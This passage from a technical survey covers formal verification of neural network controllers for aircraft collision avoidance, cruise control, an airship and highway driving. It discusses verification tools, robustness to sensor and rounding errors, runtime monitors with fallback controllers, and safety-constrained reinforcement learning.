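| climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
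| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

A strengthened advisory requires the pilot to accelerate at a third of gravity or more, instead of a quarter.

The violations include avoidable near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the network switches from an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to an advisory to descend at that rate, and the near collision follows six seconds later. In another, the network repeats an advisory to descend at 2,500 feet per minute. Both encounters start inside the invariant, so a different advisory would have kept the aircraft apart.

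The number of counterexample regions is a poor measure of risk because it depends on how finely the network divides its inputs, and a region counts even if only a small part of it contains violations. But the list of regions is exhaustive for level flight, whereas earlier work on these networks had found individual unsafe points. Engineers can use the regions to decide where to retrain a network or when to switch to a fallback controller.

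The proofs for the two networks found safe cover only those networks' decisions, not the safety of the whole advisory system. Teuber and colleagues, like Jeannin and colleagues before them, left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot. A network that always gave this advisory would pass the check. A new advisory also brings a different network into use a second later, and that network may be one of the six unsafe ones.

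For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found violations even after "do not climb" and "do not descend". In one example, the network advises "do not climb" and then advises a climb, which leads to a near collision. An advised vertical speed could be absolute or relative to the intruder, and the two readings agree only when the intruder flies level. These examples use the relative reading, so some may not apply under the absolute one.

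### Cruise control and an airship

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 neurons and another with four layers. They checked gaps from 0 to 100 and relative velocities from −200 to 200. Each check took between 47 and 300 seconds on a laptop processor, depending on the network and the approximation.

The larger network was unsafe on about 3% of its inputs. Starting from states in the counterexample regions, the researchers found a simulated run that ended in a crash after a bad decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. At the assumed braking rate of 100, the car could have stopped within about 3.1. After retraining, N³V proved the network safe everywhere except at very small gaps.

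Finer approximations did not always make the check faster. For the original large network, the check took 228 seconds without the lines, 87 with the coarsest approximation, 300 with the next finer one, and 139 with the finest. More lines produce more pieces, and each piece adds overhead. Teuber and colleagues also suspect that their replacement for maximums sometimes makes a nominally finer approximation looser. The number of spurious regions supports this explanation, since it rose from 1,889 with the coarsest approximation to 5,604 with the next.

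The third controller steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. Its envelope came from an existing safety proof that treats the wind as an opponent in a game. After 1.4 million training steps, the network completed a 30,000-step test without crashing, but the check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space.

The test drew turbulence at random, which hardly ever produces the dangerous sequences of gusts. A clean test is therefore evidence about ordinary random wind, while the envelope requires safety in every wind the model allows. Which matters more, the test or the check, depends on whether real weather can produce sustained gusts in the wrong direction, and a designer who assumes independent random gusts has no evidence about that case.

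The airship check took 4.1 hours, with each exact test limited to four seconds. N³V confirmed 72 regions with concrete violations. Where a test ran out of time, the region stayed marked as potentially unsafe, so some of the reported area may be harmless. The reported regions still cover every possible violation, but the time limit means the method loses the completeness it has in theory.

### General-purpose solvers

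In principle, a general solver for real arithmetic could take the original query and an encoding of the entire network. Teuber and colleagues tried this on the larger cruise control network, before and after retraining:

| Solver | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
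| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| N³V | violation found in 87 s | proof in 124 s |

The comparison is convincing within its scope, because the solvers include the top two entrants from the relevant track of a 2023 solver competition and the gap is too large for ordinary variation in running time to explain. N³V relies on Z3, so its advantage comes from giving Z3 small problems with two variables instead of a large problem with 256 neurons.

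Genin and colleagues had earlier proposed replacing the curved safe region with boxes and then encoding the network in linear arithmetic. On the same unsafe network, this approach had not finished after 50 hours. Genin and colleagues had not published their networks or running times, so Teuber and colleagues could compare the techniques only on their own example.

### Tools that follow the motion

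Teuber and colleagues also tested four closed-loop tools on cruise control, using several configurations of each. The starting states made up 0.009% of the region N³V had verified. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown".

They then tried to use NNV to get a result for unlimited time by checking whether any run leaves the invariant. NNV accepts only regions with flat sides, so they had to approximate the invariant's curved boundary. A region slightly larger than the invariant includes states from which no controller could stop the car, so the proof fails immediately. A slightly smaller region leaves out the states near the boundary, where a mistake matters most. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" both the retrained network and the original one, which is known to cause crashes.

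These tests favour N³V, because its developers chose the benchmark and the question. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives quite different results from the yearly competition for closed-loop tools, covering five tools and 12 problems. All five proved that a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a car at a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. NNV took 27 seconds and the others took between 0.07 and 3.1, although the fastest time relied on the assumption that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. The range of starting states was again narrow, with each car's speed, for instance, varying by only 0.2.

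The competition also includes a smaller version of the vertical collision avoidance networks, with five layers of 20 neurons. The tools analyzed ten seconds of each encounter, starting from a four-foot range of heights and one of four vertical speeds. Two of the starting speeds were safe and two led to a near collision if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. Only one starting speed was safe if the pilot chose the worst permitted acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to closed loops, took less than 0.4 seconds per case. Such tools can find dangerous encounters quickly, but their proofs cover only a few starting states and a short time.

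Closed-loop tools also have the advantage of needing only the equations of motion. VerSAILLE needs a proved envelope, and deriving one can be the hardest part of the work. The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables, and CORA proved in 30 seconds that its controller brings it to the desired height within five seconds. An envelope of the sort used for cruise control does not establish that a goal is reached, because it guarantees that the car never crashes but not that it makes any progress.

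Curved conditions remain a weakness of these tools. In the spacecraft docking problem, the permitted speed increases with the distance from the target. No tool solved the full problem in 2025, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear condition. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. Mosaic could handle the condition in polynomial form but not the network, which uses the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU. Someone would also first have to derive an envelope for the spacecraft.

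### Barrier certificates and newer verifiers

Learned barrier certificates are also meant to ensure safety for unlimited time, but they do not require a known envelope. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is positive at the start, negative in every unsafe state, and unable to change from positive to negative while the system runs. The states where it is positive form an invariant. For the braking car, p − w²/10 would work if the controller brakes hard enough. When no such formula is known, researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate and must then prove that it has the required properties everywhere.

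That proof was the obstacle in 2024. According to Teuber and colleagues, related methods for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 neurons in similar settings. For continuous motion, researchers had verified certificates only for simple linear controllers. The conditions on a certificate are nonlinear, so most of this work used general solvers such as dReal. Teuber and colleagues suggest that N³V could check certificates too, but did not try it.

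By 2026, ordinary network verifiers had partly caught up. Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN now handles expressions that combine networks with products, squares, sines and other operations, joined by "and" and "or". It can also bound the derivatives that certificates for continuous motion require. Its input region must still be a box, so a condition that applies only inside a curved region becomes a requirement that every state in the surrounding box either lies outside the curved region or satisfies the required inequality.

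The envelope query has the same form. For the braking car at closing speeds of at least 5 m/s, every state must satisfy at least one of these:

- p ≤ w²/10, so the state lies outside the invariant;
- u = 5, so the network brakes fully;
- p − w + u/2 > (w − u)²/10, so an emergency stop is still possible afterwards.

A verifier that splits the input box can accept a small box once one of the three conditions holds throughout it. Boxes that cross the edge of the invariant are difficult because the first condition fails in the part inside the invariant, and the third fails in the part outside, where even full braking leaves too little room. Only u = 5 can hold throughout such a box, and the bounds must prove it exactly, since splitting further creates no margin. For the example network, this works wherever the outer neuron is provably inactive. A network that only came close to full braking would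 rightly fail the check, because no weaker braking is enough at the very edge.

Mosaic's exact test can settle cases with no margin. On these cases, α,β-CROWN could keep splitting boxes until it times out. But each exact test is much slower than bounding a box, so α,β-CROWN's speed should matter more as queries grow.

### Limits of scale

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues checked were the aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only a tiny region around one input, such as an image with slightly altered pixels. N³V covers the full range of inputs, and Teuber and colleagues cite comparable work on such global properties that had reached 100 ReLUs. Size also constrains closed-loop tools, and no network in the 2025 competition had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The results were very similar to those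 of 2024, and the returning tools verified only one more case.

The number of inputs may limit Mosaic sooner than the number of neurons, because the worst-case complexity is doubly exponential in the number of inputs. The cruise control networks have two inputs and the aircraft networks three, which keeps the exact tests small. A controller that used all 12 state variables of a quadrotor would be much harder to check, even if it had fewer neurons.

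Teuber and colleagues identify a different bottleneck for further case studies, which is that few existing neural network controllers are safe for unlimited time. A complete check could end in a proof only for those few.

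## Rounding, sensor error and mismatched models

An N³V proof applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. In a real car, the sensors measure the gap with some error, the processor rounds its results, and the brakes deliver slightly more or less braking than commanded. The equations of motion are also approximate, since they leave out slopes and worn tyres. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, covers such errors only if the envelope's model includes them. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that many dL models assume ideal sensors, computers and actuators for simplicity.

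### A braking envelope with no margin

The braking car's invariant, p > w²/10, relies on brakes that deliver exactly 5 m/s². If they deliver only 4.9 m/s², the car needs 10.2 m to stop from a closing speed of 10 m/s, instead of 10 m. If it starts with a gap of 10.1 m, it is inside the invariant but hits the other car even under full braking. With a smaller error, the car still crashes, but only from states closer to the invariant's boundary. At 4.999 m/s² the stopping distance is 10.002 m, so a gap of 10.001 m is too short. The controller can't compensate, because it is already commanding full braking.

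Teuber and colleagues found the same weakness in the cruise control envelope from the 2024 study. Their example is a robot that approaches a wall at distance p and sets its velocity v at least every T seconds. If the robot can only move forwards, the envelope permits every v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. This is safe in exact arithmetic, but a robot at the wall will hit it even with the command v = 0 if its wheels creep forwards. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the robot may creep a little in every cycle and can never back away. A robot that can reverse can correct such errors.

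### Robust envelopes

The paper defines robustness as a game. An envelope is robust to given errors if this formula is valid:

`Init → [( before; ctrlᵈ; after; plant )*] Safe`

The program `before` distorts the state that the controller sees. The program `after` restores the true state and distorts the command. For the robot, with errors of at most δₚ in the position and δᵥ in the velocity, they are

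`before = ( p₀ := p; e := *; ?(|e| ≤ δₚ); p := p + e )`

`after = ( p := p₀; ε := *; ?(|ε| ≤ δᵥ); v := v + ε )`

The superscript d gives the choices inside ctrl to Demon, who is the controller here, as in CESAR, and the good demon of the title. His opponent, the bad angel, chooses the errors and the timing.

An ordinary safety proof shows that every permitted command is safe when there are no errors. A robust envelope always gives the controller at least one permitted command that stays safe under every allowed error. When all errors are zero, this means the envelope has no gaps. The coasting-only envelope has gaps, so it is not robust even then.

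Solving the game directly is hard, so Teuber and colleagues prove that a condition in real arithmetic is sufficient. It uses the invariant I and the controller monitor M. For every state x in I and every possible measurement of x, there must be a command u such that

- M accepts u for the measured state, and
- M accepts every command that the errors can turn u into, for the true state x.

An algorithm can always decide this condition. For the reversing robot, it holds if δᵥ is at most half the top speed. This is because the robot must command a retreat speed of at least δᵥ at the wall, and the error may double that speed, but the result must not exceed the top speed. If the robot moves between two walls a distance W apart, δᵥT must also be at most W/2, because the possible positions after one cycle span 2δᵥT.

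The condition can fail for a robust envelope if the only states where it fails are ones the system never reaches. A tighter invariant may then help. In many dL proofs, the system can start anywhere in the invariant, so a failure there always means the envelope has a real weakness.

### Checking a network with errors

A robust envelope may still permit commands that become dangerous under errors, so the network needs its own check. For errors in the measurement and the command, the query for the verifier is

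`I(x) ∧ |e| ≤ δₓ ∧ |ε| ≤ δᵤ ∧ ¬M(x, nn(x + e) + ε)`

The paper's main theorem is that if no combination of x, e and ε satisfies the query, the network keeps the system safe for any number of cycles and any errors within their bounds. The proof is the earlier induction, except that it relies on the envelope allowing the command the actuator delivers in the system's true state. The theorem covers every kind of error that a program without loops or differential equations can describe. Existing verifiers still work because they can treat e and ε as extra inputs.

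If the envelope is not robust, no network can pass. At p = 10.1 and w = 10, the monitor of the braking car accepts 5 m/s² but rejects 4.9. With a possible error of 0.1, the query therefore has a solution for every network. An engineer who skipped the robustness test might keep retraining the network with no chance of success.

The braking car needs an envelope based on a braking rate of only 4.9 m/s², which full braking always meets or exceeds. The invariant becomes p > w²/9.8, so at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the required gap grows from 40 to 40.8 m. At p = 50, the lowest acceptable command rises from about 2.34 to 2.6 m/s², including 0.1 m/s² to allow for the error. Teuber and colleagues also revised their cruise control envelope so that it no longer requires exact full braking, and used KeYmaera X to prove the new version safe and robust.

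### Choosing the precision of the network

Small controllers often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with an implied binary point. With eight binary digits after the point, truncation turns 0.1 into 25/256, or about 0.0977. With this weight, the example network would brake at 2.19 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² when p = 80 and w = 20. Braking harder is the safe direction, but in a larger network many errors combine and can make the braking either too hard or too gentle.

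Once the check has proved that the control loop tolerates an error of δ, a tool called Daisy looks for a fixed-point version of the network that uses few bits and stays within δ of the exact one. It starts with short numbers and lengthens all of them until the calculated worst-case error is within δ. Then it shortens individual variables wherever the error stays within that limit. Daisy can't process a network's matrices and loops, so Teuber and colleagues write them out as individual operations beforehand and restore them afterwards. A compiler from the chip maker Xilinx turns the result into a circuit for a configurable chip.

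For the robot, the formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) replaces the network, with T = 1. At the wall, the robot backs away at 0.5. If the sensor reads 0.25 too far, that speed falls to 0.256, and if the wheels also add 0.25 in the wrong direction, it falls to 0.006. With 10 in place of 9.5, the formula passes the exact check but has no margin at the wall. A uniform 32-bit version of the controller has an error of about 0.000005 and takes 68 clock cycles. Since the proof allows an error of 0.25, Daisy could reduce the numbers to at most 17 bits, which takes 30 cycles.

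The case studies use larger networks:

| Controller | Error bound | Check without errors | Check with errors | Code generation | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h | 567 |
| cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h | 579 |
| aircraft, after "do not climb" | 25⁻³ (about 0.00006) | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.73 h | 655 |
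| aircraft, after "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h | 656 |

All four networks passed. The first network and the two aircraft networks are the ones that passed the exact check in the last section. The last three networks choose the action with the highest score, so a tiny error near the boundary between two actions can change the decision. The check must show that either action is acceptable there.

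With uniform precision, the cruise control networks needed 32 bits and the aircraft networks needed 42. Mixed precision, which uses different lengths for different variables, saved 2% to 6% of the bits and almost no time. The benefit for these networks is that the guarantee extends to the rounded network for unlimited time.

The proofs for the networks in the first case study and the aircraft study assume perfect sensors, because their error models disturb only the command. The robot is the clearest example with both command and sensor error. Daisy's target was also the whole error bound of 1.0, which leaves no room for actuator error. An engineer who expects the actuator to be off by 0.4 would have to lower the target to 0.6.

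Other tools verify the fixed-point network directly by reasoning about its bits. This problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These tools also don't accept the polynomial conditions over real numbers that envelopes produce.

### A neural car controller on a simulated highway

Errors in the equations of motion or in the assumed behavior of other cars can be much larger than rounding errors. Prebet and colleagues encountered these errors in a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference, which supplied a written specification and the highway-env simulator. The task is to prevent collisions between the controlled car and the cars around it on a single lane.

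Their dL model has the form

`( other; (ctrl ∪ ?(t < t₀ + T)); limits; motion )*`

where t₀ is the time at which the controller last ran. The other car may choose a new acceleration at any moment. The controller may skip a turn if it ran less than T seconds ago, so its reaction time can vary. The program `limits` sets a car's acceleration to zero when it comes to a stop or reaches top speed.

The model already allows for imprecise brakes. Let B be the strongest braking of either car and b the weakest braking the controlled car can rely on. If the controlled car has speed v₁ and follows a car with speed v₂, the free distance g between them must satisfy

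g > v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B).

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with B = 5 and b = 3 m/s², g must exceed 60 m. The controlled car needs an extra v₁T to hold its speed for another T seconds, and to accelerate it needs the same extra distance as in the train example. If the controlled car is in front, the same argument applies in reverse, with the other car accelerating and top speed replacing standstill. KeYmaera X checked both cases.

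The network scores three actions, which are brake, idle and accelerate. Prebet and colleagues derived a monitor with ModelPlex and applied it in three ways. Monitoring replaces a rejected action with a fallback controller's action. Shielding picks the highest-scoring action that the monitor accepts. Verification uses N³V to check the network in advance, as in the last section.

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per setting, all starting inside the invariant. The reward is the simulator's own measure of driving performance.

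| Car ahead | Network alone | With monitoring | With shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulator's default | reward 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| emergency braking | reward 5.44, 99.6% crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

The default simulations showed no problem, but N³V found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from one state in each region produced 538 crashes with the default traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all 538 crashes with the default traffic.

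Prebet and colleagues then changed the training. They started 80% of the runs inside the invariant, gave other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round, and assumed brakes of exactly 5 m/s². The new network had two layers of 16 neurons and had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-braking simulations. N³V still found 11,059 counterexample regions, from which the simulator produced 4,852 crashes with default traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. This check included up to three more cars and assumed that each was faster than the one behind it.

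### Where the model and the simulator disagree

In 221 of these crashes, the car would have crashed in the simulator even under full braking, although the proof guarantees that full braking prevents a crash. The cause was the simulator's Euler method, which moves a car at constant speed for a short step and then updates the speed. For the braking car at a closing speed of 20 m/s, ten steps per second give a stopping distance of 41 m instead of 40 m, and a hundred steps give 40.1 m. A car with a gap of 40.5 m would therefore crash only in the coarser simulation. With finer steps, the false crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

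The study found several other differences:

| | Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "brake" | slows a moving car | lowers a target speed, so the car may accelerate |
| cars ahead | may brake hard at any time | rarely brake hard |
| own brakes | may deliver only the guaranteed minimum | always deliver the maximum |
| starting states | all admissible states | apparently a small subset |
| speeds | between zero and a maximum | occasionally outside these limits |

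The first difference would have made the proof irrelevant. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s responds to "brake" by lowering the target to 15 m/s, so it still speeds up. Prebet and colleagues switched to direct control of the acceleration and trained new networks. The cars ahead follow the Intelligent Driver Model, developed to study congestion. A network trained in such traffic has few chances to learn about emergency stops.

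Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated the written specification as correct, but acknowledge that in other projects the error may be in the model. Their proof covers the model's motion, and the simulator deviates from it, so the absence of crashes with monitoring and shielding is partly an empirical result.

### What can be done about a mismatch

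The simplest remedy is a wider margin. Engineers can prove the envelope safe for a range of braking rates and reaction times, as in the highway model, or require robustness to a given error. The guarantee then holds even if the values vary during a trip. But the envelope becomes stricter, and the proof does not show that the range is wide enough for a real road.

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions about the environment. ModelPlex can turn the equations of motion into a formula that tests whether two successive measurements fit the model. If the braking car starts at p = 50 and w = 20 and brakes fully, the closing speed should be 15 m/s after one second. A reading of 16.5 means the brakes delivered only 3.5 m/s². But the warning comes too late, since the car has 31.75 m left and needs 38.9 m at that rate. Such a monitor must also tolerate normal differences between the model and the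 measurements. In the highway study, the full test would have switched off the shield in most states, because this type of shield intervenes only where the environment fits the model. Prebet and colleagues therefore tested only whether the state was in the invariant.

Mitsch proposes comparing safety margins in simulation and in use. A numerical version of the controller monitor measures how far a decision is from being unsafe, instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Engineers would record these margins in simulation, model how they vary across scenarios, and look for differences during operation. For example, the braking car's margin, p − w²/10, should stay at 10 m under full braking from p = 50 and w = 20. If the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², it falls to 8.2 m within a second, which gives a useful warning while the car can still stop in time. Mitsch presents this as an open challenge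 and reports no test of it. Engineers would also have to find out why the margins changed, since the cause could be unfamiliar traffic, a poor simulator or something else.

| Measure | Errors covered | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| robust envelope and network check | sensor, rounding and actuator errors within the modeled bounds | the bounds and the equations of motion are correct |
| fixed-point tuning | rounding inside the network | Daisy and the chip compiler work correctly |
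| ranges for brakes and reaction time | any values within the ranges | the real values stay within them |
| environment monitor | deviations that show up in measurements | there is still time to react |
| margin tracking | differences between simulation and use that change the margin | the scenarios are comparable and someone acts on the warning |

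## Envelopes during training and operation

Six of the eight aircraft networks failed N³V's check for level flight, and both highway networks failed theirs. An envelope can still make such a network usable. A monitor can block commands outside the envelope during operation, and the network can learn to avoid those commands if the envelope is used in training.

### A monitor with a fallback controller

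The controller monitor that ModelPlex derives from an envelope contains only arithmetic and comparisons, so a processor can evaluate it in every control cycle. Mitsch uses it as a switch between the network and a fallback controller, a simple controller already proved safe. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The sensors measure the state x.
2. The network computes a command u.
3. The monitor tests whether the envelope permits u at x.
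4. If it does, u goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback controller's command goes there instead.
5. The system holds the command until the next cycle, at most T seconds later.

The fallback controller acts in time if four conditions hold:

- The system starts inside the invariant.
- The envelope permits the fallback's command in every state of the invariant.
- A new command takes effect at least every T seconds, and the model allows for any delay between measuring and acting.
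- The system moves as the model predicts.

Every command that reaches the actuators then lies in the envelope, whichever controller produced it. The envelope's safety proof therefore covers the combined controller for any number of cycles.

A monitor prevents the crash that the example network causes when the car starts at p = 50 and w = 20. At 4 s, the monitor rejects the network's command to brake at 1.91 m/s², and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s² instead. The gap stops shrinking 0.95 s later, at 2.31 m. By the next call, the gap is slowly widening, so the monitor accepts the network's command to coast.

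A monitor that checked only the state would allow the weak braking at 4 s, because the car is still inside the invariant. It would trigger full braking only at 5 s, when the car no longer has room to stop.

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues designed a monitor with a fallback for an autonomous US Army ground vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a series of points with a given heading and speed, and a neural network was meant to drive it faster and more accurately than the existing controller. They proved that a safe action keeps the vehicle in the safe region, and that one is available in every safe state until the vehicle reaches its target. Their model assumes flat ground, instant steering and a controller that can act at any moment, even exactly at the edge of the safe region. The proof therefore does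 not cover a controller that reacts late. The monitor worked well in a simulation close to the model, but Kopylov and colleagues say the model must match the real vehicle more closely.

An ordinary fallback proof gives no guarantee once a disturbance has pushed the system out of the invariant. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) therefore check short-term and long-term safety separately. Their monitor allows a temporary loss of long-term safety while a fallback controller that plans ahead steers the car back. They tested it in a racing simulator with obstacles. Monitoring software can also contain errors. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) extended the guarantee down to the machine code, and it holds even if the controller is untrusted.

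### Monitoring or proof before deployment

Teuber and colleagues check a network before anyone uses it, whereas a monitor checks each command as the network issues it. The two approaches differ in several ways:

| | Proof before deployment | Monitor with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| commands covered | all that the network can give inside the invariant | those that it actually gives |
| access needed | the network's weights | its inputs and outputs |
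| after retraining | a new check | no change |
| work in operation | none | one formula per cycle, with a fallback controller on standby |
| if the network is often wrong | the check fails and lists the regions | the system stays safe, but the fallback often takes over |

Both guarantees depend on the equations of motion. A monitor can protect networks too large for any verifier to check, but it does not show how often it will have to intervene.

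Interventions can reduce performance because a fallback controller is designed for safety and little else. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, monitoring reduced the first network's average reward in default traffic by about 5%, while shielding did not reduce it because it followed the network's own ranking of actions. A strict envelope causes more interventions. Kopylov and colleagues found their first safety condition too conservative in practice and had to relax it and revise the proofs. Mitsch considers frequent intervention undesirable and wants training to make it rare.

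### Restricting exploration to permitted actions

Many controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. The learning program, called the agent, tries actions in a simulator or a real system and receives a numerical reward for each result. It gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. An agent that explores freely will also try dangerous actions, which can cause harm if it learns on a real vehicle.

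Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, restrict this exploration with a method they call justified speculative control. It needs two monitors from the same proved model: the controller monitor, and a model monitor that tests whether the last movement agrees with the equations of motion. Each learning step works as follows:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state.
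2. If they fit the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If they don't, the agent may choose any action.
4. The agent observes the result and updates what it has learned.

The third step is speculation. Once the measurements contradict the model, the safety proof no longer justifies restricting the controller's actions, and a forbidden action may help.

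Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning if the model describes the environment accurately. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The guarantee also extends to the finished controller if a known safe fallback is available. But the envelope must permit at least one action in every state the agent reaches, because otherwise learning stops.

They tested the method on a simple cruise control with three actions and compared it with unrestricted learning. Both agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-term reward for each action in each state. The tests covered 12,848 starting states from which a crash was avoidable:

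| Training steps | Method | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | restricted | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | unrestricted | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The restricted agent never crashed, during or after training, and kept a steady distance more often. But even after 100,000 steps, it lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the unrestricted agent. Fulton and Platzer write that their method reduces these cases, but in their results it increased them. The envelope always permits braking, so it prevents crashes but not overcautious driving.

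In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of shifting the relative position by two units, which broke the model's assumptions. The restricted agent then crashed from between three and seven starting states, depending on how long it had trained, while the unrestricted agent crashed from more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model. With a 50% chance of a shift, crashes fell from 41 to 34. With a 5% chance, they fell only from three to two. Fulton and Platzer call these results preliminary, and differences this small could be due to chance.

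*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) continues this line of work with shields based on safety proofs that contain parameters. However, Qian and Mitsch (2023) point out in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* that using a shield during training can make the agent less safe in operation unless training also teaches it to return to safe states. They use the monitor to shape the reward rather than to block actions.

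### Turning the monitor into a safety margin

A true-or-false monitor gives an agent little to learn from, because it rejects a near miss and a gross error alike. Qian and Mitsch convert the formula into a number, the safety margin, using these rules:

| Part of the monitor | Margin |
|---|---|
| a > b or a ≥ b | a − b |
| a = b | −\|a − b\| |
| P and Q | the smaller of the two margins |
| P or Q | the larger of the two margins |
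| not P | the margin of P with its sign reversed |

At p = 50 and w = 20, the braking car's condition is 30 + u/2 > (20 − u)²/10. Its margin is −10 m for coasting, −1.4 m for braking at 2 m/s² and 2.6 m for braking at 3 m/s². The monitor rejects the first two commands, but the margin also shows that the second is much closer to acceptable.

Equations need an exception because their margin is never above zero. Under the rule for "and", for example, the condition "u = 5 and p > w²/10" would have a margin of zero for full braking at any gap inside the invariant, whether the car had one metre to spare or a hundred. Qian and Mitsch therefore ignore an equation while it holds and use the margin of the other condition.

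They prove that the monitor always accepts a command with a positive margin and always rejects one with a negative margin. If the monitor mixes strict and non-strict inequalities, it may accept or reject a command with a margin of zero.

### Adding the margin to the reward

The simplest version leaves the ordinary reward for speed or comfort unchanged when the monitor accepts the command. When it rejects the command, the agent receives

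ordinary reward + safety margin,

and the negative margin acts as a penalty. Qian and Mitsch don't reward positive margins because these are largest deep inside the envelope, so the agent might learn to drive too cautiously.

The agent receives the penalty when it issues the bad command rather than when the cars crash. In the example run, the network brakes too gently at 4 s and the cars collide at about 5.3 s. If the agent were penalized only for collisions, it would have to work out which of its earlier commands was at fault.

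However, the margin at 4 s is only −0.018 m, so the penalty would hardly affect learning. Another problem is that a monitor may combine metres with metres per second squared. Qian and Mitsch address both problems with scaling functions, which can apply to the whole margin or only to the parts that involve certain variables. One of their functions for speed limits cubes violations larger than one and takes the cube root of smaller ones, so both grow. It would turn −0.018 into about −0.26, whereas cubing it would bring it close to zero.

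A scaling function must preserve the sign of the margin, which separates permitted commands from forbidden ones. If an engineer added 3 to every margin, braking at 2 m/s² from p = 50 and w = 20 would score 1.6 instead of −1.4, and the agent would receive a bonus for a command that the monitor rejects. Even when the sign is preserved, the penalty can still be too small. In some of Qian and Mitsch's experiments, agents with weak penalties briefly broke the safety condition.

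A third version, potential-based shaping, rewards the change in the margin from one step to the next. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the last margin minus the first. Adding this reward is known to leave the best policy (rule for choosing actions) unchanged. It can speed up learning, but an unsafe policy that was best under the original reward will still be best.

### What the driving experiments measured

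Qian and Mitsch trained agents to drive as fast as possible through zones with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. They replaced the simulator's hand-written speeding penalty with margins from an adapted train protection model. In one setting, the car had to meet a lower limit before its zone began. In the other, it had to meet each limit only by the end of the zone. This second setting was deliberately unusual, to test whether the formal model could influence the agent's behavior.

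| Reward | Meet the limit by | Training epochs to converge | Violations of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| margin | start of zone | 1,250 | some agents, where the limit fell |
| margin | end of zone | 1,750 | none |
| scaled margin | end of zone | 3,000 | on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| potential-based | end of zone | 2,250 | none |

The agent with the hand-written reward needed about 3,000 epochs of training. It also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the reward may not fully explain the difference in training time. This agent performed best on the original reward, while the others generally stayed further below the speed limit.

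The scaled agent did learn the unusual behavior. It tended to reach 80 km/h near the end of that zone, and then entered the next zone too fast. The formal model can therefore affect what an agent learns, and so could an error in the model.

### Checking compliance after training

Shaping the reward does not guarantee that an agent will be safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* makes this objection to reward optimization in general. Training improves the average reward over the states it visits, so an agent may accept a rare penalty in return for faster driving, or may never visit the dangerous states during training. Qian and Mitsch's results support the objection. Some of their agents still broke the rules, and Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield for those agents.

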